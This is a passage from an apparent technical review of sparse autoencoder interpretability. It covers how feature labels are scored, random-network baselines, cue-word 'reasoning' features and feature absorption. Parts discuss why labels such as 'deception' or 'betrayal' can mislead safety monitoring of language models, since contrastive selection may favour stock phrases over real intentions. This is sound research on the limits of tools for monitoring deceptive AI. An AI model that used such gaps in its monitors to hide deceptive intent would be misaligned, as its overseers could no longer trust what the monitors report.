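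A label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could identify the right verbs when they were marked, but not which passages would activate the feature. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings of the labels, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

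In these tests the feature fired on half of the passages, so guessing would score about 0.5. Random labels scored 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, while the pipeline's labels had medians of 0.76 and 0.74. A typical label is therefore much better than a random one, but a scorer using it still misclassifies about one passage in four. Some of those errors come from the scorer rather than the label, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores.

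### How a wrong label can score well

EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrates two kinds of bad label with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A test reveals such errors only if it includes passages where the label wrongly predicts whether the feature fires.

Standard tests often contain few of these. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, scores each label on 14 passages. It draws ten at random, takes two from the feature's strongest examples, and samples two with probability proportional to activation. The passages used to write the label also come from the strongest examples and from activation-weighted sampling. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs for diffusion language models, still uses much the same method.

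Suppose a feature fires on every word that begins with "coff" and on nothing else, and its label is "references to coffee". The table below shows how that label would score on two invented tests. In the first, all four passages that activate the feature happen to mention coffee, and the ten random passages have nothing to do with coffee. For the second test, someone who suspected the label was wrong chose the passages.

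| Passage | Label predicts | Feature | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "coffee" | Fires | Fires | 4 | 4 |
| Contains "coffin" or "coffer", but no coffee | Silent | Fires | 0 | 3 |
| About espresso, with no "coff" word | Fires | Silent | 0 | 4 |
| None of these | Silent | Silent | 10 | 3 |
| **Correct predictions** | | | **14 of 14** | **7 of 14** |

On the standard test, the label has perfect specificity and sensitivity. On the harder test, with the same feature and label, four of the seven passages where the feature fires are about coffee (57%), and the feature fires on four of the eight passages about coffee (50%).

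The first test is likely to turn out this way. If "coffee" is 30 times as common as "coffin" in the corpus, and those are the only words that activate the feature, four random firings will all be on "coffee" 88% of the time. A describer that gets 40 random firings has a 73% chance of seeing at least one "coffin". It might still ignore that example, because the instructions in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline allow it to leave out uninformative examples.

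A real feature in their study resembles the coffee case. Given the feature's strongest examples, the describer produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from across the feature's whole activation range, it produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. But 0.74 was also the median for labels in their other tests, so the score alone would have given no reason to suspect the narrower label.

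The random passages are also a weak test, because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage rarely contains the word a feature fires on. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a certain context. For a feature labeled "deception", a random passage about football or tax law is just as unhelpful, because a label such as "used-car sales" could pass the same test.

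Average scores may also be less stable than they look. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench and advises against using two of them. He found that the others were worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed, and that their scores varied more than assumed when he re-evaluated the same SAE with a new random seed.

### Good scores from untrained networks

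Even a label that predicts a feature's activity well may be weak evidence of what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing or almost nothing, and put their features through the same kind of labeling pipeline.

They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three randomized versions. The first had its original weights from before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In the third, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token on the way in and out of the model) and replaced all other weights with noise.

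The researchers also needed a case where the labels should fail, so they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token every time it occurred. The word "coffee" would then enter the model as a different vector each time, leaving no consistent pattern for an SAE to find.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels. Their main measure was the fuzzing AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the deliberately scrambled case stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomized one.

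A network with random weights still gives each token a consistent vector, and its layers can preserve much of the difference between one token and another. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "coffee" in a network that can't predict the next word, and it could also find one for "betray". A describer might label that feature "betrayal" and get a good score, even though the network can't plan to betray anyone.

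It would be a mistake to conclude that features in trained models are just as empty. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$. A feature that fires only on "coffee" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there depend more on context and meaning. In randomized models it tended to be lower, and their features did not become more complex with depth. The score was blind to this difference. High average scores are compatible with abstract, learned features, but they are also compatible with a list of words.

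Training the SAE seems to matter for the score even when training the language model doesn't. When Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE whose own weights were random, its labels scored only 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The result may depend on how one builds the random dictionary, however. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports random baselines that remain competitive with a fully trained SAE on four standard metrics.

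### Why the describer names a topic or a motive

A feature might serve to make a certain next word more likely, or to help the network attend to an earlier token when it processes later ones. The passages given to the describer don't show either function, so it can only report what they have in common. This is usually a topic, but in passages about people it is often a motive, because writers explain what people do by giving motives.

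Suppose a feature fires at the comma in sentences such as "I have always supported you, but the board wants a change", and makes the word "but" more likely. The passages that activate it most strongly might include a manager praising someone before firing him, a politician backing out of a promise, and a suitor ending a relationship. From these passages, a describer could reasonably label the feature "false reassurance", and the label might score well on similar passages. But the feature would also fire when a chatbot tells a user "Your code is well organized, but it has a bug", and then the label would make honest criticism look like manipulation.

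The "treacherous turns" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could be mislabeled in a similar way, although nobody has shown that it is. The passages printed for it fit both a feature that represents betrayal and one that predicts a change of direction.

Two details of the pipeline probably make the problem worse. The passages are only 32 tokens long, or about two dozen words, and the evidence that a speaker is lying rather than mistaken may be a page earlier. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts. It should recognize a passage that contains the word "lied" more easily than one in which somebody lies. The instructions also ask for a short description and forbid a list of possible interpretations, so even if two interpretations fit well, the user sees only one.

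Even when a label names the right topic, users may not be able to predict from it which way the feature pushes the model. Ronge and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study of steering, which found that features with labels about discrimination could affect discriminatory output, but not in a predictable direction. They would rather researchers ask how manipulating a feature changes the output and how reliably they can predict that change.

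### Descriptions from outputs, counterexamples and weights

One proposed repair brings the feature's effect on the output into the description. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. The cheaper one takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and applies the operation that the model uses at its last layer to turn activations into scores for words:

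$$\mathbf{w} = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

One method has a language model write a description from the words with the highest and lowest entries in $\mathbf{w}$. The words with the highest entries are the ones the feature most directly promotes. The other method clamps the feature to a high value on random text and records which words' scores change the most. For the invented "false reassurance" feature, either method should find words such as "but" and "however".

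Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one generated while steering the model with the feature and two while steering it with other features, and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

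Descriptions from activating text generally did better on the input test, and descriptions from outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 points. Combining them worked best, and for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. But the best descriptions of residual-stream features passed the output test only about 66% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and the input test is lenient. "References to coffee" would easily pass the input test for a "coff" feature, because the activating sentences would mention coffee and the others would not.

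They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

One of their examples shows why a feature's effects on the output are not enough to label it. The feature fires mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. Someone who looked only at its effects might label it "war", which would be alarming in a model that gives business advice. Its inputs and effects together suggest "trade war" or "bidding war".

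The output methods can also work on features with no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 features of Gemma 2 that had never fired on the text used to label them, using the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in another part of the network. Paulo and colleagues found features with a clear effect on the output but no simple pattern in the input, such as one that promotes words about reputation. In their tests, features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects.

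Another approach keeps the text but looks for cases that would prove the description wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activity on them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address the complaint that descriptions are too broad. They search for "close negatives", sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and they break descriptions into structured parts so that a feature can have more than one meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, also look for counterexamples to the labels of features described as reasoning.

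Close negatives would catch one of the two errors in the table for the coffee feature. If a sentence about espresso doesn't activate the feature, the description "references to coffee" is too broad. But a mention of a coffin does activate the feature, so it can't be a negative, and finding it requires a wider search for positive examples. Likewise, if a "deception" feature also fired on polite refusals, close negatives would not reveal it.

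A third group of methods doesn't use text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's role from the weights of the SAE and the model. They compare the feature's encoder direction with input token vectors to see which words activate it, and its decoder direction with output token vectors to see which words it promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-ranked words are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few words. For output words, about 24% and 26% of features in two sizes of Gemma 2 met this standard.

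Those percentages depend on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose, so they don't measure the share of features that mean something. For each of three measures, the cutoff was the median for one chosen layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. Within those limits, the classification works well. It agreed closely with a language model's classifications of the same features, with a mean kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a semantic feature also changed the score of its top word more than switching off a comparable non-semantic feature did.

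Liu and Deng then looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one token to another. Some features strongly influence which earlier tokens a token draws information from, and others make a token more likely to receive attention from later ones. In each test, switching off a feature of the first kind changed attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as switching off a matched feature, and for the second kind the median was at least 9 times. A description based on activating passages would assign such a feature a topic and miss its effect on attention.

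Their results also suggest a better description of the coffin feature, "promotes words that begin with 'coff'." In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Ronge and colleagues studied, features in early layers tend to respond to words in the input, while those in late layers tend to promote words in the output. The coffin feature is in layer 29 of 32. When it was turned down, the model still wrote about a burial but avoided the word "coffin," which fits this description better than it fits any topic.

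Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to write the description directly from a feature's decoder direction. They report that it works on features it was not trained on, on other dictionaries and, with a small adapter, on features from other models. It may still have some of the problems of labels written from text, depending on the descriptions it learns from.

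Word lists can also mislead when the label is something like "deception". A feature that promotes "liar", "lied" and "lying" would easily pass the test for a semantic feature, though it might only help the model write about liars. A feature that tracked lying in the abstract might fail because it promoted different words in every lie.

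## "Reasoning" features that respond to cue words

Researchers often use contrastive selection to find features for a broad behaviour, such as reasoning or deception. They collect texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, and keep the features whose activity differs most between the two sets. But the sets usually differ in wording too. "Wait", "But" and "Let me" appear much more often in the output of models that reason before answering than on web pages, so a feature that only detects "wait" can separate reasoning from other text quite well.

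Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often "reasoning" features respond to cue words. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires much more on reasoning than on other text, stays quiet on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and still fires on reworded reasoning. They found no such features in six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, across 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer, dataset and selection method).

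### Choosing the candidates

The reasoning texts came from two collections of chain-of-thought traces, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. One collection, s1K, covers 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other, General Inquiry, covers 6,000 questions on many subjects. The non-reasoning texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

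$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{R} - \bar{a}_i^{NR}}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{R}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{NR}$ are the feature's average peaks on reasoning and non-reasoning text, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. If the peaks average 6 and 4 with a standard deviation of 2, then $d = 1$. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the 14 main configurations, so they separated reasoning text from Pile text, but not sharply. In one configuration where the candidates averaged 0.83, peak activation was higher on a random reasoning text than on a random Pile text only about two times in three.

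The contrast also doesn't isolate reasoning. A chain of thought about a maths problem differs from a web page in topic, layout and use of the first person, and any of these differences could put a feature on the list. Ma and colleagues followed earlier studies in using this contrast, so their results are a fair test of common practice. A stricter contrast, such as the same problem answered with and without written steps, might produce better candidates.

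### Adding the cue to other text

A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't activate just because a few particular words appear. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, then inserted some of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, which included putting three of the feature's top ten tokens at the start of the passage, scattering tokens through it, replacing existing words, and inserting a three-token sequence. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by whichever method had the largest effect.

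If the insertion raised a feature's activation by a statistically significant amount, they called the feature token-driven at a $d$ of at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. They called all other features context-dependent. The table gives the percentages for six of the configurations.

| Model and reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
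|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, s1K | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, s1K | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% across all 22. These figures include weak effects. With only large effects included, the range for the main configurations drops to between 23% and 66%, and the range for the two Gemma 2 models is 1% to 8%. With 500 passages on each side, chance alone would seldom produce a $d$ of 0.2, even in the best of eight attempts. But an effect that small means only that the words slightly increase the feature's activation,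 and the feature may also respond to something else.

The results for activation size are similarly mixed. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting tokens raised the candidates' mean activation from about 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on reasoning text. The median, which a few very active features can't dominate, rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

### Keeping the reasoning and removing the cue

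The context-dependent features might still have represented reasoning. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, look for counterexamples for up to 20 of these features per configuration. Gemini received each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote five non-reasoning passages that fitted the hypothesis and five paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages. The researchers ran these through the model under study and returned the results to Gemini, repeating the process for up to ten rounds.

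Suppose a feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts is 100. A non-reasoning passage counted as a false positive if it pushed the feature above 50, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5. The search stopped once Gemini had three of each. (This resembles the revised automated descriptions in the previous section, but here the aim was to refute a claim about the feature rather than improve its label.)

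Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine, and it was highly confident about 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features from the other eight configurations. The paper gives the length of 153 searches, three quarters of which ended within two rounds.

Many of the features respond to the way people introduce a plan. In Gemma 3 4B, feature 13167 fires on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", and a passage beginning "First, I need to catch my breath" activated it as strongly as a plan for answering a question. Feature 13118 fires on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china. Feature 14872 was active on a worked answer about sharing 17 candies between two children. It stopped firing when Gemini rewrote the answer impersonally, although the rewrite kept the division and the remainder.

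Some of the false positives are less convincing. One passage that activated feature 14872 describes someone working out whether a car's tires need air by finding the recommended pressure and looking for a tire that seems low. Another passage, which activated feature 4510, is about a prisoner who has to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return. Ma and colleagues count both as non-reasoning, but both people are working out how to get what they want, so a planning feature should fire on these passages. The passages do show that neither feature fires only on abstract thought.

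Some paraphrases instead lose the reasoning they were meant to preserve. In one of the original passages for feature 491, the writer plans an answer about the ethics of AI, while the paraphrase only states where the ethical risks lie. The content is similar, but the planning is gone, so it is not an error that the feature does not activate. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so a faulty paraphrase like this could affect the results without being caught.

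A score of zero out of 374 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Tian and colleagues found that even features with clear meanings often have poor sensitivity, so a determined search might find failures in almost any of them. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels, such as one for a landmark, would provide a comparison. If those features failed nearly as often, the zero would be evidence more about SAE features in general than about reasoning.

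### Why sparsity favors a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect cue features. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a cue that nearly all reasoning texts share, such as "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is spread over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to the cue and to each other. Along each of them, $b\mathbf{g}$ has a normally distributed component with mean zero and variance $b^2/(k-1)$. The average energy (squared length) of $b\mathbf{g}$ is therefore $b^2$, regardless of $k$.

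They then assume an ideal dictionary with one feature for each of these $k$ directions, which could rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ exactly without the sparsity penalty. With the penalty, the best code moves every value toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any value smaller than that to zero. The toy SAE in the first section did the same when $\lambda = 0.4$ turned 3 into 2.8.

The cue pays this cost once and comes out as $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part pays it on every direction, and if there are many directions, most of its values are too small to survive. The theorem bounds the average energy that does survive:

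$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\Psi(u), \qquad \Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the sparse code. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5b$, so a value must exceed $0.25b$ to remain nonzero.

| Directions in the varied part, $k-1$ | Standard deviation along each | $u$ | Bound on surviving energy | Exact value |
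|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.25b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | $0.10b$ | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

The last column comes from an exact formula that Ma and colleagues derive as a step toward the bound. With 100 directions, only about one value in 80 is large enough to be kept. A cue with the same total energy as the varied part ($a = b$) would keep a value of $0.75b$, and therefore 56% of its energy, in both cases.

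They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values. The share of the varied part's energy that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

For $K = 10$ and 1,000 directions, that is about 17%.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the varied part averages to zero, which means that different pieces of reasoning have only the cue in common. If they also shared another direction with a steady strength $c$, the code would keep $c - \lambda/2$ of it, just as it does for the cue. So the theorem shows that a sparse code discards whatever has no common direction, but it assumes that, apart from the cue, reasoning has no such direction. A real dictionary also has thousands of overlapping directions chosen by training, and could give common kinds of reasoning their own features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge how simplified the setting is, and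 offer the theorem as motivation for the experiments.

Later evidence suggests that the assumption fails for at least one kind of reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Token Scale*, 2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, instead of on single tokens, and looked for a feature for each of five kinds of reasoning. One was backtracking, where a writer gives up one approach and tries another. Backtracking can occur without any typical cue word, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." The cue word "wait" also appears in sentences with no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance."

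After Wang and colleagues removed the cue words from backtracking passages, the feature from one passage-level SAE still detected 66% of them, while features from two ordinary token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. One of the token-level SAEs had the best detection rate on the original reasoning passages, so a test on those passages alone would have favored it. This supports Ma and colleagues' suspicion of token-level features. But differently worded backtracking passages evidently have something in common in the network's activations, and a sparse dictionary was able to capture it.

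### Features that seem to help with reasoning

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for reasoning features in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They compared solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with reference solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that were much more common in R1's. They then scored each feature of a smaller R1 model by how active it was from two tokens before these words to three tokens after, and lowered the score of any feature that responded to only a few of the ten. They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

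Steering with some of these features improved the model's answers. Feature 61104 had the best result, raising the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7% (from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems). Galichin and colleagues had first tested all 46 features on another benchmark, MATH-500, where nine raised accuracy by at least half a point and eight lowered it by up to four points. They kept those nine, so their reported MATH-500 gains partly reflect that selection. The AIME gains don't have this bias, but they amount to one or two problems for each of the other steered features the paper tabulates.

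It is also unclear why the answers improved. Steering usually lengthened the model's reasoning, by as much as 20.5% on MATH-500. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to a model's word use and output length improved its scores on reasoning tests. A feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could have the same effect without representing reflection.

Galichin and colleagues' other experiment is harder to explain by cue words alone. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the base for the small R1 model, and then continued training it on reasoning texts, on the R1 model's activations, or on both. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original SAE, and only 4% had one after reasoning texts were added with the base model unchanged. With both the texts and the R1 model, 51% or 60% had one, depending on which was introduced first. A feature that merely detected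 "wait" should have appeared once the base model was given texts full of that word. However, fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, and the researchers acknowledge that their method would then miss the match.

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE for their R1 configurations but chose features by Cohen's d, so they didn't test these 46 as a group. In their own steering study, they strengthened only three features, all in Gemma 3 12B, and described the changes in accuracy as minimal or negative. One of the features lowered the score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that the steering disrupted the model's output in general, so it is weak evidence about whether the feature represents reasoning.

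The way they chose the features may be part of the reason. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features chosen for what activates them are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant, and that features chosen for their effect on the output work much better. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose features by their effect on the output. They keep the roughly 1% that most promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, then rank those by how well they steer the model toward it. With these features they could redirect a model from wrong reasoning to right reasoning, which improved accuracy by seven percentage points. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested a model on maths problems. They copied a small set of features from a run with written reasoning into a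 run without it, which made the correct answer more likely.

These results show that such features can be useful. Ma and colleagues don't deny this, but they dispute what the features should be called. The cue itself may help start the reasoning. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in part of the training data for Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The opening words that led to the most correct maths answers also moved the model's activations closer to those on reasoning traces. A feature that detects "Okay" could therefore matter to how the model reasons, but "reasoning" would still be a misleading label for it.

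Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features with a single meaning. A feature that responds partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning would fail their tests, and information about reasoning could be spread over many features. There is some evidence that it is. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used all of an SAE's feature values together to predict whether a reasoning step was correct. Their accuracy was at least 10% better than always guessing the more common answer.

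### From reasoning to intentions

Ma and colleagues did not test goals, intentions or deception. They do discuss refusal, for which earlier researchers found features that influence whether a model refuses a request but also correlate with particular refusal phrases. The same bias is plausible for intentions, which people can carry out in many ways but often announce in stock phrases. A set of deceptive transcripts will probably contain more phrases like "don't tell him" and "he'll never notice" than a set of honest ones, and contrastive selection would then favor features for those phrases. This matters because researchers also chose features by contrast in the safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which a later section discusses.

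Two of the features that Ma and colleagues examined respond to wording that states an intention. Feature 4510 fires on "to" in phrases such as "need to" and where "to" plus a verb gives a purpose. Feature 6048 fires on "I" when a writer says what they need to or should do. An automated describer could reasonably label either one "pursuing a goal", even though the first also fires on a recipe for chocolate cake and the second on advice about sourdough.

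The theorem applies only if its assumption holds. If a network represents its various deceptions in unrelated ways, a sparse code will tend to keep the stock phrases and lose the rest. But if the deceptions share a direction, the code can keep that direction too. The theorem does not establish which is the case, so the features themselves need testing.

The car dealer's model from the first section might give an honest answer that contains suspicious phrases, such as "Between you and me, and don't tell the boss, the gearbox is failing." It might also give a deceptive answer in bland words, such as "The car has had regular services and drives smoothly." A feature that represents deceiving the buyer should fire only on the second answer.

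Examples of deception are harder to reword correctly than arithmetic problems. Anyone can check that a paraphrase still divides 17 candies correctly, but whether a reworded answer is still deceptive depends on what information the model has about the gearbox and how the buyer will interpret the answer. The researcher has to establish both again for every new wording.

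## First-letter features with gaps: splitting and absorption

A feature can respond to the right concept and still miss some ordinary instances of it. One feature for Gemma 2 2B fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption", because a more specific feature carries the general feature's information for that word instead. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

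### The S feature that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues tested spelling because anyone can check the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma a few completed lines, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then an unfinished line for a new word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations at the new word and picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

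None of the SAEs matched the probes. The letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity at a low L0 (the average number of features active on a token), and the reverse at a high L0.

The S feature, number 6510 in layer 3, has an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fires on every token starting with S and on no others. It does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds only to variants of that word, fires instead. Feature 1085's direction is about a fifth as aligned with the S probe as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much "starts with S" to the activation as the S feature would have.

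The model also uses this content. Chanin and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far the score for S fell relative to the other letters. Feature 1085, the "short" feature, had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, switching off the rest had no significant effect. So the model was getting the letter from the S content in that feature, not from something else about the word.

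To measure how common this is, they looked for words on which the probe was right but none of the main features for the letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect on the answer pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

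The absorption rate rose as dictionaries grew and as L0 fell, and it varied widely between letters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 for a standard type of SAE with an L0 of 40. Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed content or the main feature still fires weakly. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has moved information about the letter from the word to the place where it writes the answer.

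### Why training favors the gap

Absorption lowers the training loss, as an example with two directions shows. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the general direction, "starts with S", and $\mathbf{s}$ the specific one, "short". Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The specific direction never occurs without the general one, so the activation is $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ on "short" and $\mathbf{g}$ on other S words.

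An SAE with two features can reproduce both activations perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general feature | $\mathbf{g}$ | $\mathbf{g}$ |
| Direction of the specific feature | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ |
| Active on other S words | General | General |
| Active on "short" | Both | Specific only |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

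The penalty multiplies each feature's value by the length of its direction. With separate features, that gives $1 + 1 = 2$. The merged direction has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, and its feature has a value of 1. (Chanin and colleagues get 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ because the penalty in their proof ignores length. Many SAEs fix every direction's length at 1, in which case the merged feature needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ and the cost is the same as in the table.)

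The encoder can easily produce the gap. If the general feature's encoder direction is $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}$, the feature's value is $\mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}) = 1$ on other S words and $(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}) \cdot (\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}) = 0$ on "short".

Training can also get there gradually. Suppose the specific feature has taken over a share $\delta$ of the general content. Its direction is then $\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}$, the general feature's value on "short" is $1 - \delta$, and the cost is

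$$C(\delta) = (1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so every small step toward absorption lowers the loss.

In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the general direction was present in 25% of the data and the specific one in 5%. Leaving the general feature inactive on a fifth of its cases lowers the average penalty by about 10%, from $0.30\lambda$ to about $0.27\lambda$. Their SAE learned this gap, but it recovered every direction correctly when the directions occurred independently.

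The derivation also suggests why larger dictionaries have more absorption, since they have room for more specific features that can take over general content. Training also favors absorption in SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values, because absorption frees one of the $K$ places for another feature. Absorbed content stays in the code, unlike the varied content in the previous section's theorem, but a different feature represents it.

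Sometimes absorption only weakens the general feature. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general direction vary, its feature had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical case with both directions. When the specific direction occurred alone 5% of the time, the value was 0.67. Concepts like deception have fewer strict hierarchies than spelling, so partial absorption may be more common there than full absorption. Ignoring weak activations to make a label more specific may therefore exclude real cases that another feature has partly absorbed.

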